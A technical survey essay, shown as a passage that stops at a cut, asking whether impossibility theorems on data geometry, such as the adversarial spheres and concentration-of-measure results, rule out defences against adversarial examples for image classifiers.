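# Do impossibility theorems for particular datasets rule out defences against adversarial examples?

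## What the theorems claim and how the argument against defences runs

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture, stored as a list of numbers, and returns a label such as "ox" or "traffic light". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that the classifier mislabels it. Typically, the classifier labels the original photograph correctly and the altered copy incorrectly, even though a person sees little or no difference between the two. Researchers demonstrated this on neural networks in 2013. They have proposed defences ever since, and other researchers have broken most of them, usually soon after publication.

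In 2018 several groups published theorems that seemed to explain why defences against adversarial examples kept being broken. They proved that for data with a certain geometry, every classifier, or every classifier that makes some errors, has mistakes a short distance from almost every input. If photographs have that geometry, a better network or training method may not help, because the problem comes from the geometry of the data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) started from the record of broken defences and asked the question in their title, *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* Answering "yes" from the theorems takes several steps, and the theorems prove only some of them.

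### Budgets, norms and defences

Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring its size. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in that norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The so-called ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed, regardless of how much each one changed.

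Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value up or down by as much as 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and moving all of them by the full amount gives an ℓ2 distance of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1, which is within an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, but the ℓ∞ distance is also 1, about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget. A claim of robustness therefore means very little unless it states the norm and the ε.

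Norm budgets are a research convention. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the video or film a television screen, which changes the video hugely in any norm but doesn't bother viewers. So a defence that holds within a norm budget may still fail against a real attacker. But an impossibility result for small changes still applies to any attacker who can make those changes and larger ones as well.

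A defence is anything meant to reduce the damage from adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) lists the usual kinds as changing the training algorithm, altering the network's weights, or preprocessing the input. Adversarial training, for instance, trains the classifier on correctly labelled inputs that have been perturbed to fool it. Clean error and robust error both matter when judging a defence. Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share that it already gets wrong or that an attacker can make it get wrong within the budget, and robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Robust error can never be lower than clean error, since the attacker can leave the input unchanged.

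### From a dataset to a distribution

The theorems concern distributions, so both numbers are shares of a distribution, not of a dataset. MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, is a dataset, meaning a finite sample from a distribution. That distribution is the set of probabilities with which digits of every possible shape turn up when people write them. Nobody has a formula for it, let alone for the distribution of photographs.

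*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses two quantities based on the error set E, which contains every input that a classifier mislabels. The clean error, μ(E), is the probability that a random input falls in E, and d(E) is the average distance from a random input to the nearest point of E. Adversarial examples are puzzling because d(E) can be tiny even when μ(E) is tiny.

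Suppose someone defines the error set E as a particular 1% of the MNIST test images. The error is then 1% on the test set but practically zero on the distribution, because there is almost no chance that anyone will write those digits again, pixel for pixel. Gilmer and colleagues rule out this construction for that reason when they ask whether their theorem could hold on MNIST. Anyone studying the geometry of real data has to estimate it from samples, with care about what the samples can support.

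### Three definitions of an adversarial example

So far, "gets it wrong" has been ambiguous. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one, h the classifier and c the function that gives the true label. Whether an attack succeeds depends on what h(x′) is compared with, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the literature.

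They differ in a simple example where the inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely. The true label of a string is its first bit, and the attacker may flip one bit. A classifier that reads off the first bit always outputs the true label, while one that always answers 1 is no better than guessing.

| Definition | x′ counts if | Robust error, perfect classifier | Robust error, "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
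| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | 1 | 1/2 |

Against the perfect classifier, the attacker flips the first bit. The prediction changes and no longer matches the original's true label, so the attack succeeds on every input under both the prediction-change and the corrupted-instance definitions. It fails under the error-region definition, because the true label changes too and the classifier is still correct. The order reverses for the constant classifier. Its prediction never changes, so it is perfectly robust under prediction change. It misclassifies the half of the strings whose true label is 0, which gives the 1/2. The attacker can make it misclassify every other string by setting the first bit to 0, so it has no robustness under the error-region definition.

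Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees that the altered input is misclassified. They also show that the choice of definition makes no difference when the classifier is right on the original inputs and no change within the budget alters the correct label. Both conditions nearly hold for photographs and very small budgets, which is why papers on image classifiers seldom say which definition they use.

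The choice of definition matters a great deal for the impossibility theorems. A classifier that agrees with the truth on every possible input has an empty error set, so under the error-region definition it has no adversarial examples at any budget. Theorems that use this definition can therefore only concern classifiers that make errors, and proving something about perfect classifiers requires one of the other definitions. If a perfect classifier gives x′ a label that was wrong for x, either the small change moved the input across a real boundary between classes, or the task defines no true label for x′. Neither case is quite what people have in mind when they worry about a stop sign with a few stickers on it.

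### Expansion, and two meanings of "concentrated"

The geometric part of the theorems concerns how quickly a set grows when one adds a margin to it. The ε-expansion of a set is the set together with every point within distance ε of it. An attacker with budget ε can push an input into the error set E exactly when that input lies in the ε-expansion of E, so robust error, under the error-region definition, is the probability of that expansion.

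Picture a globe with its southern half painted red. Extend the paint north of the equator by a band one tenth as wide as the globe's radius, about six degrees of latitude. Red now covers 55% of the surface, which is no surprise. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions the same band brings the red to more than 99.5%. Shafahi and colleagues quote the general bound: on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with distance measured along the surface, the expansion of a half-sphere covers at least

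1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Because n is in the exponent, even a narrow band leaves almost nothing uncovered when n is large. This happens because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator. A random point is typically about 1/√n above or below the equator, which is roughly 0.03 for n = 1,000, so a band of 0.1 extends to about three times the typical height.

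The half-sphere is the best case for the defender because, by the isoperimetric inequality, it grows least among all sets covering at least half of a sphere. A ragged or speckled set of the same size has more boundary and grows at least as much. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the set's shape, so the theorems apply to every classifier of a given kind, regardless of how it works internally.

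Concentration of measure is the general name for this behaviour, in which a small expansion of any set of non-negligible probability covers almost everything. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a set with probability 1/100 that lies close to 99/100 of all points. In such a space, a classifier with 1% clean error has 99% robust error against small perturbations. Concentration depends on both the distribution and the distance, so changing the norm can create or destroy it.

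The word "concentrated" has another use in this literature, with nearly the opposite consequence. Pal and colleagues call a distribution "concentrated" when almost all its probability sits in a region whose volume is very small and shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, call such data localised, which is the better word. Concentration of measure helps the attacker, but localised data give the defender a chance, because classes packed into small, well-separated regions can have wide margins between them. Even Shafahi and colleagues, whose theorems count against defences, require that the data not be too "concentrated", by which they mean localised.

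### The argument in steps

With these terms the case against defences can be set out in full.

1. A data distribution has geometry G.
2. Under G, every classifier of kind K has errors within a small budget of most inputs.
3. Real data, such as photographs, have geometry G.
4. Real classifiers, defended or not, are of kind K.
5. So no defence works.

A theorem assumes step 1 and proves step 2. The remaining steps need separate support. Theorems differ in what G and K are, and there is a trade-off between the two.

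In the theorems for imperfect classifiers, K means having a clean error above some level, and G is concentration of measure. Gilmer and colleagues proved such a result for data on two concentric spheres, Diochnos and colleagues for uniformly random bit strings, and Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, for any space where measure concentrates. All of them use the error region. Step 4 is then true of every image classifier in use, but only because of their current performance, so it could become less true. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that if similar results held for real data, robustness would still be possible but would require better generalisation, meaning fewer errors on fresh data.

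The theorems for all classifiers put almost no restrictions on K. Shafahi and colleagues cover any classifier, even a perfect one, as long as the class under attack takes up no more than half of the space. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) also covers any classifier, and its bound is simplest when no class has more than half the probability. Both papers restrict G more heavily. Shafahi and colleagues need each class to be spread out fairly evenly over a sphere or a cube, and Fawzi and colleagues need the images to come from a smooth function applied to high-dimensional random noise. Step 4 therefore needs almost no justification, but step 3 becomes a much stronger claim about photographs.

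Some later papers confuse the two families. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that adversarial examples exist on the concentric spheres even for an optimal classifier, but the theorem for that dataset requires a clean error above zero. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) credits Shafahi and colleagues with Fawzi and colleagues' result about generated data. These errors are made in passing, but a reader who relies on them will pair K with the wrong G, and may believe that someone has proved the strong conclusion from the weak assumption.

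No theorem proves step 3, so it has to be checked by measurement. Diochnos and colleagues say that their result, like the other bounds proved at the time, does not cover the distributions that generate images or voices.

Step 5 also goes beyond what the earlier steps establish. The theorems prove that nearby errors exist, but an attacker still has to find them, and the definitions allow the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and unlimited computation. "Small" in step 2 often means small compared with the size of a typical input, which may be much larger than the perturbation a defence was built to withstand. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that their own title question was "ill-posed", arguing that every classification problem has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

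One can also argue backwards from the robustness of human vision. Pal and colleagues say that people classify photographs very accurately, though not perfectly, under small ℓ2 changes. If that is right, one of the claims that step 5 rests on must be false for photographs. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, then natural images do not come from a smooth generator with high-dimensional noise as its input. This argument is weaker against the theorems for imperfect classifiers, because there the error set depends on the true labels. Where human judgement supplies those labels, the human judge makes no errors by construction.

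## From test error to nearby errors on two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved one of the earliest theorems for imperfect classifiers, using a synthetic dataset instead of images, in *Adversarial Spheres* (later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*). They wanted a classification problem whose distribution and correct answer they could write down exactly, so that they could train ordinary networks on it, look for adversarial examples, and work out mathematically why those examples existed.

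### Two spheres and a known answer

The data lie on two spheres with a common centre and radii 1 and 1.3. To generate an example, one tosses a fair coin to choose the sphere, draws n independent numbers from a normal distribution, and rescales the list so that its length (ℓ2 norm) equals the radius. This makes every point of the chosen sphere equally likely. The label is the sphere the point is on. Most of the experiments use n = 500.

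Comparing the input's length with 1.15, halfway between the two radii, gives the right label every time, so this task doesn't require a neural network. The rule also leaves a margin of 0.15 on each side, the widest possible.

Gilmer and colleagues say that they chose 1.3 somewhat arbitrarily and did not explore how the gap between the spheres affects adversarial examples. A narrower gap presumably makes the task harder to learn, but their theorem does not depend on the gap, since it concerns errors on one sphere at a time.

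### An attack that stays on the sphere

A standard attack changes an input, within the budget, to raise the probability that the network assigns to a wrong class. Several researchers had suspected that this works by pushing the input off the data manifold, the region where real data lie. The network has had no training examples off the manifold, and the task may not define a right answer there.

To test this, Gilmer and colleagues added the constraint that the altered point must have the same length as the original. Their attack takes a small step in the direction that most raises the wrong class's probability, rescales the point to its original length, and repeats. The result is on the same sphere as the starting point, so it has the same true label and is exactly as likely under the data distribution. The three definitions of an adversarial example also agree here, provided the network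 classified the starting point correctly.

They first attacked a ReLU network, a standard type whose units output zero when their input is negative. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and they trained it on 50 million fresh samples. It made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere, but the attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

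When the attack could also use the space between the spheres, it found closer errors off the data manifold. The nearest point that the network assigned to the outer sphere was about 0.08 away on average, roughly half the distance to the ideal boundary. Its average length was about 1.07, compared with 1.15 at the boundary. But leaving the manifold can't explain the errors on the sphere.

Two-dimensional slices through the 500-dimensional space help show how such errors escape a test of 20 million points. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary is almost exactly the ideal circle. In a slice along two directions that the attack found, the network misclassifies the entire outer circle. Random sampling almost never produces a point in such a slice, because a random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates.

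The effect depends on the dimension. With n = 2 and only 100 training samples, the same kind of network made no errors on either circle. The highest dimension at which Gilmer and colleagues managed to train the network so that their attack found no errors was about n = 60.

### Deriving the theorem

Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. As before, μ(E) is its probability and d(E) the average distance to it, both now measured on the inner sphere alone. The theorem limits how large d(E) can be for a given μ(E):

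d(E) ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n.

Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The architecture, the training method and the shape of the decision boundary don't appear in the formula. The proof has three steps.

**Finding the best shape.** Suppose one could arrange a fixed amount of error anywhere on the sphere and wanted to keep it as far as possible from typical points. The isoperimetric inequality gives the answer. Among all sets of a given probability, a cap (the part of the sphere beyond some height, like the region around a pole) has the smallest ε-expansion for every ε. A point is further than t from E exactly when it is outside the t-expansion of E, which can be written E_t, so the average distance is

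d(E) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − μ(E_t)] dt.

Among error sets of the same size, a cap maximises the quantity in brackets at every t, so it also maximises d(E). The average distance to the classifier's real error set, whatever its shape, is therefore at most the average distance to a cap of that size.

The cap consists of all points whose first coordinate x₁ is above some height h. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/n. A single coordinate therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/n, and for large n its distribution is close to normal. A cap with probability μ therefore begins at h = a/√n, where a = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same height, multiplied by the radius, in a lemma used for a different purpose.

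The shortest route from a point at height x₁ to the cap runs straight towards the pole. It covers an angle θ = arcsin(h) − arcsin(x₁), so the straight-line distance between its ends is 2 sin(θ/2). In high dimensions these heights are small, so arcsin(x) ≈ x and 2 sin(θ/2) ≈ θ, and the distance is very nearly h − x₁. For example, a point on the equator is 0.1042 from a cap that begins at height 0.1040. Since x₁ averages zero, the average of h − x₁ is h, which equals the bound, a/√n.

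The formula a/√n needs a small correction because points inside the cap are at distance zero, whereas h − x₁ is negative for them. Under the normal approximation, the exact average is (aΦ(a) + φ(a))/√n, where φ is the normal density. With 1% error, this exceeds a/√n by less than 0.2%. The simpler formula becomes misleading only when the classifier gets nearly half the sphere wrong.

The proof sketch in the paper gives the distance as √2 (h − x₁), which is about 41% too large near the equator, where almost all points are. The factor √2 is correct from the equator to the pole, where a rise of 1 corresponds to a straight-line distance of √2, but near the equator a rise of 0.1 corresponds to a distance of about 0.1. The theorem still holds because the paper states it only up to a constant factor. The paper's plotted curve omits the √2, and it closely matched the measured distances from a million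 randomly sampled points to actual caps.

### What the bound allows at n = 500

| Clean error on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 0.17 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.23 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the error falls by a factor of 100,000 and the distance slightly more than doubles. Doubling the distance allowed at 1% error requires a clean error of about 1.6 in a million, roughly 6,000 times lower. Halving the error from 1% to 0.5% only raises the limit from 0.104 to 0.115. The limit grows this slowly because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly like exp(−a²/2) far from its centre. To keep errors at an average distance d, the clean error must therefore fall roughly like exp(−nd²/2).

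The same reasoning gives a lower bound on robust error. Expanding a cap by ε lowers its edge by about ε, so a classifier with clean error μ has a robust error on the inner sphere of at least about Φ(ε√n − a). With 1% clean error and n = 500, this bound is 46% for ε = 0.1, 85% for ε = 0.15 and 98% for ε = 0.2.

The average point has to be close to an error only because the dimension is high. On a circle of radius 1, a classifier could confine its 1% of errors to one short arc, and the average point would be about 1.25 away from it. At n = 500 the average distance is at most 0.10, and at n = 50,000 it is at most 0.01.

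### How close trained networks come to the bound

The theorem sets a maximum. Real networks could do much worse, since nothing stops a network from scattering its errors all over the sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues compared trained networks of three architectures with the bound at n = 500. They used the small ReLU network described above, a larger one with eight layers of 2,000 units and over 29 million parameters, and a simpler "quadratic" network. They trained the networks on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points, or on an unlimited supply. They estimated each network's clean error from 100,000 random points, and its average distance to an error by running the on-sphere attack from 100 starting points. The results were close to the theoretical curve for all three architectures, almost as if each network's errors formed a single cap.

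A few networks appeared to do slightly better than the maximum. That is impossible, so the excess must come from noise in the estimates and from attacks that missed the nearest error. The theorem doesn't predict that networks will come this close to the maximum, and *Adversarial Spheres* calls the result surprising. It offers some intuition for the quadratic network, whose errors on the inner sphere usually form one connected region, but no comparable explanation for the ReLU networks.

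This matters at least as much for defences as the theorem does. If a network were well below the bound, a better training method could move its errors further from typical points without reducing their number. For networks on the bound this isn't possible, so on this dataset, over the range measured, the only way to push errors further away was to make fewer of them.

That range has a lower end, because 100,000 samples can't measure an error much below 1 in 100,000. The very accurate ReLU network from the earlier experiment falls below it, and the bound seems to fit that network less closely. The network made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its clean error there is probably below 3 in 10 million (at 95% confidence). With an error that low, the bound allows an average distance to the nearest error of at least 0.22. The attack found errors at an average distance of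 0.18. If the errors formed a cap at that average distance, the cap would cover about 28 points in every million, and the test would have found nearly 300 errors. So this network's errors were closer than its clean error required, and the theorem accounts for most of its vulnerability but perhaps not all.

### A network simple enough to inspect

The quadratic network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. After a rotation of the axes its rule is to answer "outer sphere" whenever

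α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² > 1,

where the z's are the rotated coordinates and the α's depend on the weights that training has set. The decision boundary is therefore an ellipsoid, and its half-width along axis i is 1/√αᵢ.

The network therefore has no errors exactly when the ellipsoid fits into the gap between the spheres, which means that every half-width is between 1 and 1.3 and every α is between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. A single α above 1 creates errors on the inner sphere, around the two points where the corresponding axis crosses it, and a single α below 1/1.69 does the same on the outer sphere.

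When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on an unlimited supply of fresh points, every α ended up in the right range, so the network made no errors and the on-sphere attack found none. When they trained it on a fixed set of a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points. They used a normal approximation to estimate its clean error at about 10⁻¹¹, though they warn that they don't know how accurate the approximation is so far into the tail. Yet most of its α's were outside the right range, so the network had adversarial examples on the spheres.

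A network can have most of its coefficients wrong and almost never make a mistake, because coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 axes, so each z² is about 1/500 and the sum is close to the average of the α's. In an extreme case, half the α's could be 0.5 and the other half 1.1. All 500 would be outside the permitted range, but their average would be 0.8, and the same normal approximation gives a clean error below 1 in 10¹⁷. An attacker can undo the cancellation by shifting the point's length onto the axes where α is too high.

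For a similar reason, a classifier can ignore much of its input and still make very few errors. Gilmer and colleagues considered one that sums the squares of only some coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. When n is in the low thousands, it can ignore half the coordinates and still have an estimated clean error of around 10⁻¹⁴. They also trained a quadratic network at n = 2,000 with 1,000 hidden units, half as many as a perfect solution requires. Its estimated clean error was 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. So eliminating errors entirely may require a far larger network than making them very rare.

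*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) attacks a classifier of this type on the same spheres. The attack takes a point on the outer sphere and shrinks the coordinates that the classifier uses until their combined length is below the classifier's threshold. It then enlarges the ignored coordinates until the total length is 1.3 again. The point ends up back on the outer sphere, but the classifier now assigns it to the inner one.

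Another explanation is a shortage of data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes Gilmer and colleagues' setting as two "under-sampled" spheres, and a million points is very few to cover a 499-dimensional surface. The quadratic network's success with unlimited data supports this reading. But the ReLU network still had errors with 50 million points, so how much data is enough depends on the network.

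Training can also introduce errors into a perfect network. In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network from a perfect solution, with every α in range. They then trained it in the usual way to reduce its average loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the correct labels. The average loss on test data kept falling, but the loss on the worst inputs rose rapidly, and after 1,000 training steps the attack could find errors again. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, so a slightly wrong ellipsoid can have a lower average loss than a perfect one.

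### Robust classifiers for the same data

The rule "outer if longer than 1.15" makes no errors on this distribution, so the theorem places no limit on it. Its robust error is also zero for every budget below 0.15, even when attacks can leave the sphere. By the triangle inequality, a change of size ε alters a point's length by at most ε, and points of length 1 and 1.3 are both 0.15 from the boundary.

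No classifier can do better than that margin. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) pairs each point with its projection onto the other sphere, the point in the same direction at the other radius. The two points are 0.3 apart and have different labels. An attacker with a budget above 0.15 can move either point to their midpoint. Whatever label a classifier gives the midpoint will differ from the original label of at least one of the two points, which counts as an error under the corrupted-instance definition.

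Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, use the same definition. They note that the 1.15 rule achieves a robust error of zero, the theoretical optimum, and show that the best possible robust error jumps to one half once the budget is large enough to bridge the gap between the spheres.

The 1.15 rule was written by someone who already knew the answer, but a robust classifier for this dataset can also be learned from samples. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) showed this in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, using a fairly simple procedure that relies on the same high-dimensional geometry that causes the problem.

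In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. So two inner points are about 1.41 apart, two outer points about 1.84, and an inner and an outer point about 1.64. Garg and colleagues draw a graph that links any two training points closer than a threshold, which for these radii is about 1.49. This graph links all the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points without any links.

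A new point joins the inner cluster if it is on the inner sphere and stays isolated if it is on the outer one. Moving the point slightly barely changes its distances to other points, so its links stay the same. The procedure turns these links into numerical features using the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. A linear classifier trained on those features separates the two spheres, even under attack.

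Garg and colleagues prove that changes of up to one eighth of the gap between the radii, or 0.0375 here, leave the features unaffected except on a fraction of points that shrinks exponentially as n grows. The guarantee is for large n. At n = 500, the distance between two random inner points typically varies by about 0.03 around 1.41, nearly as much as the 0.0375 that the argument allows, so the points form one full cluster only in a higher dimension.

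The distances also explain why a more obvious method, nearest-neighbour classification, fails. It gives each input the label of the closest training point. A point on the outer sphere is usually about 1.64 from the inner training points and about 1.84 from the outer ones, so the classifier mislabels most of the outer sphere as "inner", even without an attacker.

This is consistent with the theorem because Garg and colleagues' method reduces clean error exponentially as n grows, as any classifier must to keep its errors at a fixed distance.

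Głuch and Urbanke make an already accurate classifier more robust. Their method divides the space at random into small cells and gives every input in a cell the label that the original classifier assigns to most of the data there. If the cells are less than 0.3 across, none of them contains points from both spheres, so the majority vote removes scattered errors. If the original clean error is δ, the new classifier's robust error is at most 2δ plus a term proportional to εn. That term stays small only if the budget ε shrinks like 1/n, so the guaranteed budget at n = 500 is far below the ideal rule's 0.15. They assess how close their method comes to the best possible by comparing it only with classifiers whose clean error is at least δ, which excludes the perfect classifier.

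### Why the theorem does not cover an optimal classifier

The 1.15 rule is a counterexample to the claim by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues that adversarial examples exist here even for an optimal classifier. The rule has none at budgets below 0.15, and on the sphere it has none at any budget, because its error set is empty. This is consistent with the formula, since Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) grows without limit as μ(E) approaches zero. Later in the same paper, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues contradict their own summary by noting that an ideal classifier has no error-region examples.

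The mistake is easy to make because the theorem holds for every architecture and training method, and readers can take "any model" to include a perfect one. Gilmer and colleagues state it for accuracies from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, restates the sphere result for any classifier with accuracy above one half and leaves out the upper limit. Readers may then conclude that the dataset itself makes adversarial examples unavoidable, unless they put an accuracy of 1 into the formula and get an infinite distance.

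### What "better generalisation" can and cannot do here

Gilmer and colleagues called for better generalisation because, on the spheres, their theorem reduces the question of why a model is vulnerable to the question of why it makes any errors. If something similar held for images, a defence could not succeed just by rearranging the errors, which could explain why defences had made so little progress. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the quadratic network becomes perfect with enough data, and suggested that a large enough network trained on an enormous image dataset might too. They also said it was unclear whether images obey any such theorem, and in their own test on MNIST, they found room to improve robustness without reducing clean error.

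The conclusion is sound, but the theorem shows only that low clean error is necessary for a large average distance to the nearest error. At n = 500, for instance, an average on-sphere distance of 0.15 requires a clean error on the inner sphere below about 0.04%. It is easy to construct cases where low clean error isn't sufficient.

A classifier could follow the 1.15 rule except in a very thin strip around the equator of the inner sphere, where it labels every point "outer". With a thin enough strip, the clean error is only 1 in 10 million. But almost every point of a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator, so the average distance to the strip is only about 0.036, although the bound would allow 0.23. As the strip gets even thinner, the clean error approaches zero while the average distance stays at about 0.036.

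Zero clean error isn't sufficient either, once the attacker can leave the sphere. A classifier that puts its boundary at a length of 1.001 instead of 1.15 labels every data point correctly. But moving any point on the inner sphere outwards by just over 0.001 makes the classifier mislabel it, so the robust error at that budget is one half. The spheres theorem doesn't cover these mistakes, because they occur only at lengths that the data never have, and better generalisation can't remove them, because the classifier already generalises perfectly.

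Neither of these classifiers resembles the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained. As those networks' errors became rarer, the distance to the nearest error grew nearly as fast as the theorem permits. This pattern is the real evidence for the claim that better generalisation brings robustness on this dataset. But it comes from three architectures on one artificial problem, and the ReLU network whose errors were at a distance of 0.18 departs from it somewhat.

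"Better generalisation" is also hard to use as practical advice, because the improvements that matter here are from one tiny error rate to another, such as from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, and both appear as zero on a test set of ordinary size. The clearest case is the experiment that began from a perfect solution, where the network went from no errors to errors that an attacker could find while its test loss improved.

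## Theorems that apply to any classifier with some error

The proof for the concentric spheres relies on concentration of measure, so the same argument works for any distribution with that property. In 2018 Mahloujifar and colleagues turned this observation into a general theorem.

### The concentration function

Take all the sets A that have probability at least p, expand each by ε, and find the smallest probability that results:

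κ(p, ε) = inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ p }.

This is the concentration function of the distribution. It depends on the data and on how one measures distance, but not on any classifier. The theorem is

robust error ≥ κ(clean error, ε),

under the error-region definition, and the proof takes two lines.

1. The robust error is μ(E_ε), the probability of the expansion of the error set E.
2. E is one of the sets with probability at least μ(E), so μ(E_ε) is at least κ(μ(E), ε).

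Mahloujifar and colleagues restate the 2018 result in this form in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. The proof is short because it doesn't involve working out κ, which is the hard part and has to be done for each distribution. Clean error alone can't give a stronger bound. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) point out in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that the highest robust accuracy among classifiers with clean error at least p is exactly 1 − κ(p, ε), since some classifier could make its errors on whichever set expands least.

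The 2018 paper states the theorem using only sets that cover at least half the space, because mathematicians usually prove concentration for such sets. Let t(b) be the largest share of the space that the b-expansion of such a set can miss. If the clean error is above t(b), a budget of b makes the robust error more than one half. Otherwise, at least half of all points would be further than b from every error. Expanding that half by b would miss at most t(b) of the space, which is less than the clean error, so the expansion would have to contain an error. That error would then be within b of one of those points, which is a contradiction. Adding a second budget b′ takes the robust error from over one half to at least 1 − t(b′).

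Mahloujifar and colleagues apply this to "normal Lévy families", a standard class of spaces in which t(b) is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂, usually after scaling distances so that the whole space has a size of about 1. These include spheres, Gaussian distributions, the solid cube, rotations, random permutations, and every product distribution, meaning one whose coordinates are independent. In all of them, a budget just above √(ln(k₁/p) / (k₂n)) raises a clean error of p to one half. For product distributions, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) also gives attacks that find the nearby errors in polynomial time, as long as the clean error is at least 1 divided by some polynomial in n.

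Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that "natural" spaces are more likely than not to belong to Lévy families. That may be true of the spaces mathematicians find natural, but the examples have independent coordinates or a great deal of symmetry, and photographs have neither. Neighbouring pixels, for instance, are usually almost the same colour. The 2018 paper leaves the question of whether images concentrate to future work.

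### Flipping bits

The easiest case to calculate is the Boolean cube, the set of all strings of n bits, with every string equally likely. The attacker's budget is the number of bits it may flip, measured in the ℓ0 norm.

The number of ones in a random n-bit string averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Suppose that a classifier misclassifies exactly the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. Those strings are at least about 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so they have fewer than about n/2 − 1.16√n ones. An attacker can push a typical string, with n/2 ones, into this error set by turning about 1.16√n of them into zeros. By the isoperimetric inequality for the cube, no other error set of the same size can be reached from fewer strings with a given number of flips. Diochnos and colleagues conclude that for large n, flipping fewer than 1.17√n bits raises any classifier's error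 from 1% to 50%, and flipping twice as many raises it to 99%. For every n, they prove slightly weaker bounds of 1.52√n and 3.04√n.

As images get larger, √n becomes a tiny fraction of n. An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel were black or white, n would be 784 and √n would be 28, so the attacker would need about 33 flips, or 4% of the pixels, which is enough to draw or erase a pen stroke. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. With one bit per value, the attacker would need about 450 flips, or 0.3% of the bits.

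Whether √n flips are a small change also depends on the task. Suppose the true label of a string is whether it has more ones than zeros. With n = 784, the same 33 flips are enough to change the true label of about 98% of strings. The proof doesn't require E to be a set of errors, so on the Boolean cube any class with at least 1% of the probability is also within about 1.16√n flips of half of all strings. An attacker who can make this many flips can cause a real misclassification, but could often change the input's true class too, which is not what people usually mean by an adversarial example.

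### Dohmatob's condition on each class

In *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2019) considers one class at a time and assumes a property that many familiar distributions have. Dohmatob calls the result a "no free lunch" theorem.

The condition compares two ways of measuring how much a distribution ν differs from the class distribution μ. The Wasserstein distance W₂(ν, μ) is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other by the cheapest route. The relative entropy KL(ν‖μ) measures how strongly ν reweights μ. The class satisfies the condition, known as Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, if for some σ and every ν

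W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ √(2 KL(ν‖μ)).

In other words, mildly reweighting the class never requires moving it far. Dohmatob calls σ the natural noise level of the class. For a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, σ is the standard deviation along each coordinate.

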